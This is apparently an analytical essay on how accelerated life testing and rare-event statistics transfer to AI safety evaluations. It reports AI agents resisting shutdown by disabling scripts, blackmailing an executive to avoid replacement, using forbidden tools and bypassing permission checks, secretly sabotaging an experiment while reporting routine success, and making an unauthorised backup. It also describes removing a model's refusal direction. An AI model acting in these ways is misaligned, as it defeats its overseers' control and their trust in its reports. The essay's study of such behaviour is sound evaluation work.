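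| Reason in the test | Sessions in which it could apply | Predicted failures per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 1 in 1,000, where instructions about a control are ambiguous | 200 |
| Task completion at any cost | 1 in 50, where a control blocks unfinished work | 4,000 |
| Role-play | 1 in 100,000, where the text resembles such a story | 2 |
| Goal of its own | 1 in 10,000, where the agent faces shutdown and can prevent it | 20 |

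Every row has the same test result, but the predictions differ by a factor of 2,000. The mechanisms also need different repairs, since clearer instructions would help with misreading but do little about an agent that ignores them. Risk also depends on when failures happen, because an agent with a goal of its own might fail rarely but at the most harmful moments.

Whether the mechanism in the test is the same as the one in use depends on whether we compare behaviour, reasons or computation. Suppose the agent disabled the script in the test because it was playing a role, and at a customer's office it bypasses a permission check to finish a report. The behaviour is the same, but the reasons are different. If it bypasses two such checks to finish two reports, one in English and one in French, it does so for the same reason, though the computation may differ in many details. Hardly any two runs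 would meet the condition if it required identical computation.

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the network of systems and people around it. These levels help to locate a failure but do not separate the four reasons. At the level of conduct, they list "unauthorized action" as an example of a failure mechanism, but it is a failure mode in the sense used here, and all four versions of the shutdown case would fall under it.

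A prediction needs to distinguish mechanisms only when they require different acceleration factors. Mechanisms A and B in the invented product needed separate factors because heat speeds them up by different amounts. Two batches of adhesive that respond to heat in the same way can share a factor, even if their molecules differ. Someone testing an AI system can likewise group failures that would respond in the same way to every relevant difference between the test and ordinary use.

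In the shutdown case, the test and ordinary use differ in how clear the instructions are, what is at stake and how much the scene resembles fiction. The four reasons respond differently to these changes, so the prediction has to be made at the level of reasons. For a test that only runs ordinary tasks more often, the level of behaviour is enough, because the tasks have not changed and each reason should drive behaviour about as often as it does in use. If two reasons lead to the same behaviour in every feasible test but to different behaviour in use, only evidence about the computation can distinguish them. Such evidence is scarce, and according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, practically all useful safety assessments today measure behaviour because researchers don't understand well enough how these models work internally.

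The agent's own account of why it disabled the script is weak evidence, since, as Pan and colleagues point out, a fluent chain of reasoning can be a justification produced after the fact. But a tester can repeat the test with instructions that clearly allow the shutdown. If misreading was the cause, the agent should then leave the script alone. Failures in the same test may also have different causes. If 15 of the 20 failures came from misreading and 5 from role-play, the predicted rate would be about 150 failures per million sessions, nearly all of them from misreading. This is the competing-risks method, and as with hardware, it requires the tester to establish the cause of each failure.

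### Where the analogy breaks down

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not wear out with use. If the tasks come from a stable distribution and each run starts afresh, a constant failure rate is a more natural assumption for a model than for a bearing. But a whole AI system can still deteriorate. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) measured steady growth in memory use in every application it tested, all written by language models, although such a trend does not prove ageing by itself. An agent that stores notes between tasks can also accumulate false or outdated ones, and its failure rate may rise with age as a result.

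Hardware tests rely on differences between units. If 10 randomly chosen circuit cards survive, the engineer learns something about the rest of the production line. Ten copies of an AI model, however, have the same weights. Trivedi recounts that researchers in the 1970s expected an identical copy of a program to fail under the same workload as the original. He argues that switching to a copy often works when the failure came from errors that built up while the program ran, such as leaked memory, because the copy starts without them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies given the same task can behave differently, but they share the same weaknesses, so the sample that matters is the sample of tasks. Copies are also poor checks on one another. If each of three agents misses a dangerous command 1 per cent of the time, all three will miss it once in a million cases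 if their errors are independent, but once in a hundred if they always make the same error. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together.

An AI system also changes during use, because a developer may replace its model within months and alter its instructions or tools in between, whereas a satellite component stays in orbit for 15 years as built. Pan and colleagues warn that changing the model, instructions or tools can invalidate earlier evidence, so engineers must retest the affected parts. Developers therefore have less need to extrapolate over years. They face a harder extrapolation, from thousands of test runs to the millions or billions of uses a model may have before they replace it.

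The largest gap is that no law links pressure to the failure rate. Matias and Trivedi (2011), in *Accelerated life tests and software aging*, explain that an accelerated life test assumes that stress shortens the system's life. Even that is uncertain for an AI system, since a warning that the stakes are high might make a model respond more carefully. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman that fitted accelerated failure-time models to conversations in which someone keeps pressing a language model until it contradicts itself. Abrupt changes in meaning between turns sharply raised the risk. The statistical tools can therefore describe failures under pressure, but a good fit to hostile conversations doesn't establish the failure rate in friendly ones.

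Research on human error has a rough substitute for such a law. Jamshidi and Sadeghi (2021), in *Application of Accelerated Life Testing in Human Reliability Analysis*, reproduce a scale on which high stress doubles the probability of error and extreme stress multiplies it by five. They propose using such factors as accelerating variables in tests of worker fatigue. Their data are 15 records from a lathe workshop, too few to establish a general relation. A single multiplier also applies equally to all errors, although haste might cause many more slips of the hand without causing more misunderstandings.

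An adhesive bond responds to heat the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. Extreme pressure can make a scenario less believable and therefore easier to recognise as a test. A fall in the failure rate could then mean that the model handles pressure well, or only that it recognised the test.

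## Speeding up an AI test by repetition and reweighting

A tester can avoid this ambiguity by leaving the situation unchanged and running it more often, as with the washing machine bearing. If the queries are like those in ordinary use, the failures should come from the same mechanisms, and the tester needs no law linking pressure to the failure rate. The obstacle is the number of runs needed. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 96 million independent runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Researchers have reduced the number of runs needed by extrapolating from queries that almost cause a failure, and by making failures more common and then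 correcting the estimated rate for the increase.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Many evaluations sample one answer per query and record whether it was a failure. But a model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time, because its choice of words is partly random. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour of interest. If *o* is an answer that the model gives to query *x*, and *B* is the behaviour, then

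$$p(x) = P\left(o \text{ shows } B \mid x\right)$$

If a tester samples only one answer, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will usually look as safe as one with a probability of zero. Measuring the probability itself shows the difference. Engineers did something similar with the light-emitting diodes when they measured how far each had dimmed instead of waiting for it to fail.

Jones and colleagues use these near misses to predict what will happen with many more queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The worst query in a batch of *n* should have an elicitation probability of roughly $Q(n)$. A tester with 1,000 queries can estimate $Q(100)$ and, less precisely, $Q(1{,}000)$, but has no direct evidence about $Q(100{,}000)$.

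To extrapolate, they convert each probability *p* to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with *p* and has no upper limit. They then borrow a result from the statistics of extremes. For a wide range of random quantities, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution, which means that the fraction of queries above a high score ψ falls off exponentially:

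$$P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx e^{-(\psi - \alpha)/\beta}$$

Setting this fraction equal to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives a straight line in ln *n*:

$$\psi(n) = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. The table shows an invented example with only two measured points, for simplicity.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
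|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.021 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score. The worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, although no query in the evaluation produced it more than 0.1 per cent of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second value had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 5.9 per cent, nearly three times as high.

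A developer may care more about the chance of any failure than about the worst query. If each of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, no single query would look dangerous, but there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call this combined chance the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

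For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries meant to extract harmful information, 100,000 for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. In most cases they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the network instead of thousands of samples.

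Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, including evaluations with as few as 100 queries, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28 per cent of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The difference is also a reason to fit only the highest scores, since most queries are harmless and their scores are little help in predicting the worst ones.

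The probability of one fixed sentence is only a proxy for the probability of harmful help, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In some cases, no evaluation query succeeded more than half the time, but at least one query in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75 per cent of those cases.

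Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts without hostile users. They wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked a model two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Where no instructions in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, both errors were larger and the gap was narrower, at 0.14 against 0.18. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise this kind of questionnaire, and Jones and colleagues accept that the answers might not reflect what a model does on an open-ended task.

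### When test queries differ from real ones

In all these experiments, the evaluation and "deployment" queries came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they studied a change in the number of queries but not in their distribution. The results therefore support extrapolation to more queries of the same kind.

Even when the evaluation and deployment draw queries from the same distribution, a small evaluation can miss a rare type of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual file format that makes the model fail half the time. An evaluation with 900 queries has a 98 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment with 90,000 has an 83 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other queries, and the line through them could still be straight. This is the same problem as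 the masked mechanism in the invented product, whose Arrhenius plot was also straight.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. The line on the graph would indeed be only slightly longer, but each further tenfold increase in queries gives a rare type another chance to appear.

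If the test queries and deployment queries have different distributions, an estimate can be wrong even when the fit is good. Developers can reduce the difference by drawing test queries from past use or a small public trial, much as Musa's operational profile keeps a software test close to ordinary work. These records still can't include uses that people haven't yet discovered.

### Making failures common and weighting them back

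In *importance sampling*, the tester draws rare, dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Engineers who test automated vehicles have used this method for years.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, note that US drivers have a police-reported crash only about once in 530,000 miles. Testing only the worst scenarios would be quicker but would not give a crash rate, because it ignores how likely those scenarios are. Jones and colleagues make a similar objection to searching directly for prompts that make a language model misbehave, since the search may find failures too rare ever to happen in use.

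Zhao and colleagues started with 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded on the road. From the cases in which the gap was closing, they fitted probability distributions for the size of the gap and the time left before a collision. They then simulated an automated car behind drivers who cut in more dangerously than usual. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a lane change *x* on the road and $f^*(x)$ is its density in the simulation, the crash probability is

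$$P(\text{crash}) = E_{f^*}\left[I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{f^*(x)}\right]$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not, and $E_{f^*}$ is the average over simulated lane changes. If a certain kind of cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. With this correction, 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving, an acceleration of 2,000 to 20,000.

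R. A. Evans would have dismissed such a factor in a life test. It is easier to defend here because the simulation changes only how often each cut-in happens. A short gap in the simulation is meant to be the same short gap that drivers sometimes leave on the road, so the known weights can replace a law like Arrhenius's, which relates a severe condition to a mild one.

But the weights are only as accurate as the distribution $f$, and the shortest gaps, which matter most, have the fewest records. The simulated car must also respond as the real one would, and the simulation must give every kind of crash some chance of happening. This simulation covers only cars that cut in ahead, so the estimate doesn't include crashes with pedestrians.

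A tester could reweight an AI agent's tasks in the same way. In the shutdown example, a control blocked unfinished work in one ordinary session in 50. The tester could run only such sessions and divide the failure rate by 50. This works if the sessions are a fair sample of those in real use, for instance if they are drawn from usage records. An invented scenario has no known frequency, and if nothing like it happens in use, its correct weight is zero, however often the agent fails in it. The distribution of an agent's tasks is also much harder to describe than that of lane changes, which a few numbers can summarise.

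### Reweighting a model's answers

Testers can calculate the weights exactly for a language model's answers, as opposed to its tasks. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of those in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query.

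To show that such answers exist, they first gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

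Another AI model judged the answers. At this scale, if it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would make 63 per cent of the requests appear to produce a harmful answer. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge erred less often than that. If false alarms were equally likely for every model and request, they could account for at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

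Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of each model. They compared the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction in that activity associated with refusing, and partly removed it. This *steered* model complies more often. They sampled its answers, had the judge label them, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.

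Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the steered model gives it 20 per cent of the time. Each harmful answer from the steered model gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the steered model, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful answer.

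The steered model may well comply for different internal reasons than the original, but this does not bias the estimate, because the weight depends only on how likely the original model is to write the same text. The tester therefore calculates the unaltered system's failure rate instead of assuming it, so importance sampling, unlike Arrhenius extrapolation, can use failures from an altered mechanism.

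In the experiments, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less informative for the rarest failures, because if the true probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 samples contain no failure. Angell and colleagues also report some estimates far below one in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

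The more serious danger is a kind of failure that the steered model rarely produces. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers in two ways. It complies at once in 1 answer in 10,000, and in 9 in 10,000 it begins with a refusal but then gives the instructions anyway. A steered model that has lost its tendency to refuse will comply at once much more often, but may give the second kind of answer only, say, once in 100,000. In 99.5 per cent of tests with 500 samples, the second kind would not appear, and the estimate would be about ten times too low. In the remaining tests, a single such answer would have a weight of 90 and make the estimate about 180 times too high, so the estimates are correct on average even though nearly every individual one is wrong.

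The tester could not detect this from the 500 answers, since about 100 of them would be harmful and their weights would look consistent. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns that importance sampling can dangerously underestimate risk in this way without any diagnostic detecting it. The paper develops a remedy from the earlier *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), in which a neural network learns which conditions lead to failure. With a suitable guarantee on the sampling, the tester can estimate bounds on the failure probability. The 2021 paper demonstrates this on driving algorithms, where the conditions are much easier to describe than the possible answers of a language model.

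Angell and colleagues reduce the danger by mixing in the original model's word probabilities, so that any answer that model could give remains possible in the test. But an answer can still be too unlikely to appear among 500 samples.

Exact weights for answers also don't solve the problem of unknown queries. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

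They did predict the worst risk among unseen rewrites fairly well from a sample of 30 per cent of all the rewrites. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution by construction.

### Turning up the sampling temperature

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's weights. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the model's answers. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) sends the same prompt many times and counts the failures. It also uses *sampling temperature* as a stress. This setting controls how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next words. At zero, the model always picks the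 most likely word, and higher settings make unlikely words more likely to be picked.

For a single choice between two words, if the odds of a word are *r* at sampling temperature 1, they are exactly $r^{1/T}$ at temperature *T*. A word with a 1 per cent chance at temperature 1 has a 0.3 per cent chance at 0.8 and a 0.01 per cent chance at 0.5. Raising the temperature makes an unlikely failure more common but a likely one less common, so it does not necessarily speed up failures.

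Broadwater's results fit this. In a calibration study with one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5 per cent at temperature zero to 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1.0, an overall acceleration factor of only 1.4. In the main study, Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rate stayed broadly flat in three of them, including the same Gemma model, and fell from about 8 per cent to 3 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

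Another version of the paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), states that failures increased with temperature in the main study too. The comparison with equal numbers of trials at each temperature doesn't support this.

The breakdown of failures at temperature zero helps to explain why the overall rate is hard to interpret.

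| Type of failure at temperature zero | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1.26% | 5.36% |
| No explicit refusal of a harmful request | 0.46% | 14.14% |
| Gibberish | 6.10% | 0% |
| All failures | 7.82% | 19.50% |

At temperature zero, nearly four fifths of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish. If a higher temperature had removed all the gibberish, a total failure rate of 3 per cent would mean that the other failures had risen from 1.7 to 3 per cent. The model would then have become more dangerous even though its overall failure rate fell. The published breakdown covers only temperature zero, so it can't show whether this happened. As with competing risks in hardware, the remedy is to estimate a separate rate for each failure mechanism, or at least each failure mode.

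The comparison between models also depends on which failures are counted. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if gibberish counts as a failure, and 11 times as often if it does not.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate incidents in deployment, and gets about 19,500 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That figure applies to queries like those in the benchmark, which come from categories such as fraud and weapons. If one real query in 1,000 resembled them, and the others caused no failures, the estimate would be about 20 per 100,000.

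Repeating prompts also adds less information than the number of answers suggests. The 90 prompts produced 9,000 answers per model at temperature zero, where repeated answers tend to be similar. Gemma's failure rate would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points if all the answers were independent, but about 8 points if each prompt either always failed or never did. Broadwater's temperature comparison accounts for this by calculating uncertainty across prompts, but more repetitions can't replace a wider range of prompts.

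### Where repetition breaks down

Each of these methods works best when nothing carries over from one run to the next. That assumption is often reasonable for a chatbot that answers single questions, but much less so for an agent that works for hours. Broadwater says APST does not model long-term drift, users who adapt, correlated failures or agent memory.

Suppose an agent can no longer read its original instructions after 150 tool calls, and then ignores a ban on deleting files. A million sessions of 20 calls each would never show this failure. The tester can run many long sessions at the same time, but can't replace them with short ones.

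Reweighting also becomes harder as sessions get longer. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations that multiplies the weights for successive answers. If each turn independently raised the number of samples needed by half, a 20-turn conversation would need about 3,300 times as many samples as a method without that penalty. The extension also needs a simulated user to write the replies, so the estimate depends on how closely the simulation matches real people.

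An agent that keeps notes may fail in its sixth week because it stored a false note in its second week. A tester can run six weeks of tasks without pauses and keep the notes, but the files and people around the agent will not have changed as they would in six weeks of real work.

Separate runs also can't reproduce how agents affect one another. Suppose each of 100 agents fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, one will fail about every ten days. If one agent's error spreads to all the others, all 100 may fail together once in 1,000 days. The average failure rate is the same, but the second case could do far more damage, and tests of single agents would not distinguish the two cases.

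Finally, people learn which queries work. In the invented forecast, the worst of 100,000 queries had about a 2 per cent chance of producing the behaviour each time it was sent. Someone who suspects it might work can send it 100 times, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, and then share it with others. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues assume that hostile users do not adapt in this way. They suggest updating the forecasts with live queries, which could reveal such a shift once it had begun, though possibly after the first harmful answers.

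## Raising the pressure on an AI system

Running ordinary tasks a million times won't show what an agent does in situations those tasks rarely contain, such as learning that it will be replaced that afternoon. Testers therefore create such situations by adding deadlines, threats, conflicting goals or powerful tools, and count how often the agent breaks a rule. This is more like testing a part in an oven than running a washing machine more often, so how well it predicts ordinary behavior depends on whether the pressure speeds up something that already happens in ordinary use.

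### Six kinds of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which an agent can finish a task with either of two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. The scenarios cover cyber security, biological and chemical weapons, and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources.

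Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the cause is a fault in the underlying system that it can't repair. The agent can keep trying, give up for the moment or use the forbidden tool. It begins with only the task message and then receives up to 12 messages of rising pressure. It has up to 12 turns at each of these 13 stages, or 156 in all, and can see the whole history throughout. The run ends early if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

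Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, threats to the agent itself, offers of more power, scarce resources, or weak oversight. For time, the deadline ranges from more than six months away at the lowest intensity to less than an hour at the highest. The messages also come from increasingly senior sources, starting with automated notices and ending with top executives. Sehwag and colleagues call the weak-oversight pressure "evaluation awareness", but its messages tell the agent that people are checking less of its work, which is different from the agent recognising a test.

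Across 12 models, the agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of runs before any pressure message and in 46.9 per cent by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, at 10.5 per cent, up from 2.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0 per cent, up from 37.1. The six kinds of pressure had similar effects on average, with final rates ranging from 42.8 per cent for offers of power to 49.0 per cent for money.

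The name of the tool often mattered more than the pressure. In one scenario, Sehwag and colleagues renamed a tool from "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode", without changing its function or the warning against using it. With harmless-sounding names like this, the average final misuse rate rose to 64.2 per cent. For o4-mini, all 12 pressure messages raised misuse from 7.8 to 15.8 per cent, and the harmless-sounding names raised it to 59.3 per cent. Many real tools have bland names, so a test with alarming ones may underestimate misuse in practice.

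Ignorance of the rule probably did not cause the misuse. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they could use the harmful tool, more than 99 per cent of the answers were no. But a direct question draws attention to the rule in a way that a long task does not. In their written reasoning, the agents most often justified the misuse as necessary to finish the task, and many cited the pressure.

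Even the runs without pressure messages are far from ordinary use, because the safe tool always fails and a forbidden substitute that works is always available. The 18.6 per cent rate therefore applies to a rare kind of situation.

### More pressure or more chances

The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent could come from longer exposure rather than pressure, since the first figure covers at most 12 turns and the second up to 156. If an agent had the same chance *p* of misuse at every stage, whatever the messages said, its chance of at least one misuse over 13 stages would be $1-(1-p)^{13}$, which is higher than its chance in a single stage.

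| Model | Misuse before pressure | Misuse by the last message | Total expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

GPT-4o's total is almost exactly what repetition would produce. Gemini 2.0 Flash's is twice what repetition would produce, so the messages, or the repeated failures of the safe tool, probably changed its behaviour. The first two models fall well below the benchmark, perhaps because a model that has declined the tool once tends to keep declining it. The benchmark is crude, since it treats each stage as independent of the earlier ones and all scenarios as equally risky. To isolate the effect of pressure, testers would need a comparison group that received 12 neutral reminders.

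If pressure worked like heat, each stronger message should also carry a higher risk than the one before. Readers can estimate this risk from the published breakdown by message, counting only the runs in which the agent had not yet used the forbidden tool.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Task message only | 4% | 4% |
| Pressure message 1 | 11% | 28% |
| Message 2 | 2% | 29% |
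| Message 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Message 6 | 6% | 6% |
| Message 9 | 4% | 1% |
| Message 12 | 4% | 1% |

GPT-4o's risk of misuse jumps at the first pressure message, drops, and then stays at a few per cent however severe the messages become. Sehwag and colleagues describe its decline as gradual because its cumulative misuse climbs steadily, but a cumulative total can only go up, even when the risk at each message is falling. Gemini 2.0 Flash's risk falls almost to zero. On average across the models, 58 per cent of all misuse had happened by the end of the first and mildest pressure message.

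Strong pressure could still have an effect even when the risk falls, because the scenarios in which a model gives way easily drop out early and leave the harder ones, much as weak units in a mixed batch of hardware fail first. Testers could avoid this problem by applying a single level of pressure to each group of fresh runs. Until they do, these results provide no relation that can be extrapolated to the mild pressure of everyday work. The overall increase also varies too much between models for a common acceleration factor, from 1.3-fold for Qwen 3 8B to 21-fold for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

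### Adding a tool that can do harm

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) describe risk as "context-dependent rather than gradual", with failures that appear only once certain conditions are met. They asked two openly available models to make transfers in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several payments. In one version, the models could only respond in text. In the other two, they had a transfer tool, which let prohibited transfers go through in one version and blocked them in the other.

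| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules | Mistral 7B broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that violations rose from zero in text to as many as 85 per cent with tools, but the zero was certain in advance because a model without a transfer tool can't make a transfer. The models' written advice is a fairer comparison. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, while Mistral did in 18 per cent of the arithmetic and emergency requests. Llama's results therefore support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's words are a poor guide to its actions as an agent.

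The experiment can't establish a threshold, because the five types of request do not form a scale. Llama also broke the rules in 63 per cent of the plain requests, where a threshold account would predict few failures. Emergency wording cut that rate to 12 per cent, an acceleration factor of about 0.2, but raised Mistral's from zero. A tester who used emergencies as the stress would have concluded that Llama was the safer of the two, though it broke the rules far more often in routine requests.

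Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 per cent of the arithmetic requests but completed one in only 41 per cent, and conclude that blocking hides many attempts. Blocking can do this, but 41 is exactly half of 82, and only 50 of the 100 runs with tools allowed the transfer. If they counted completed transfers as a share of all 100 runs, they would get this result even if every attempt succeeded when allowed.

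### Threats and conflicting goals

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described some widely reported pressure tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 16 models from several companies play "Alex", an agent that reads a fictional firm's email. Alex learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Alex is also instructed to serve American interests, which the firm is abandoning. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent.

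Anthropic then removed the conflict over goals and kept the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65 per cent to 1 per cent. With neither threat nor conflict, no model attempted blackmail. In a parallel scenario about leaking military blueprints, the only leak without pressure was by Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 runs.

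These comparisons are good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail in the test. They also suggest that pressure acted as a trigger rather than speeding up existing behaviour, since no blackmail was observed without it. For a single model, 100 runs without blackmail rule out only a rate above about 3 per cent, and a much lower rate could still matter in a widely used agent. How often blackmail would occur in ordinary use depends on how often agents meet such a threat or conflict, which the experiment does not measure.

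Anthropic also arranged the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way out. The chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already tried to change his mind, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude models misbehave. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, as saying they went through hundreds of prompts. The 96 per cent rate therefore comes from a scenario that the researchers had selected because it produced a high rate. But they had not tuned the prompts to other companies' models, most of which also attempted blackmail.

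The old scenarios have less effect on newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of the espionage and blackmail scenarios. Every model clearly refused the espionage, and some of the blackmail runs hit a length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The newer models may be better behaved in general, or they may have learned to handle these scenarios, which have been public for a year. The paper calls for harder and less public ones.

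One of the new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) involves an agent at an AI company that has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. In one run it replaced the key data with zeros, so that the experiment would finish normally but change nothing, and reported a routine success. Across 220 runs, the other 11 models secretly intervened once, when Kimi K2.6 made an unauthorised backup.

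Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work in 13 of 20 runs and told the team, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 2. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's rate may be low only because nobody searched for a version of the scenario that would affect it.

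### Confusion about the instructions

A model may also break a rule under pressure because it has misunderstood which instruction takes priority. Palisade Research, a US non-profit, raised this possibility in 2025 when it gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on, in up to 97 per cent of runs in some versions of the experiment. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere.

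Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models faced conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. The models they tested stopped resisting when told that the shutdown took priority. Palisade replied with further experiments. Clearer and more emphatic instructions reduced the resistance, but some models still resisted. Wording that suggested the model's survival was at stake also changed how often models resisted. Surprisingly, the models obeyed less often when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions.

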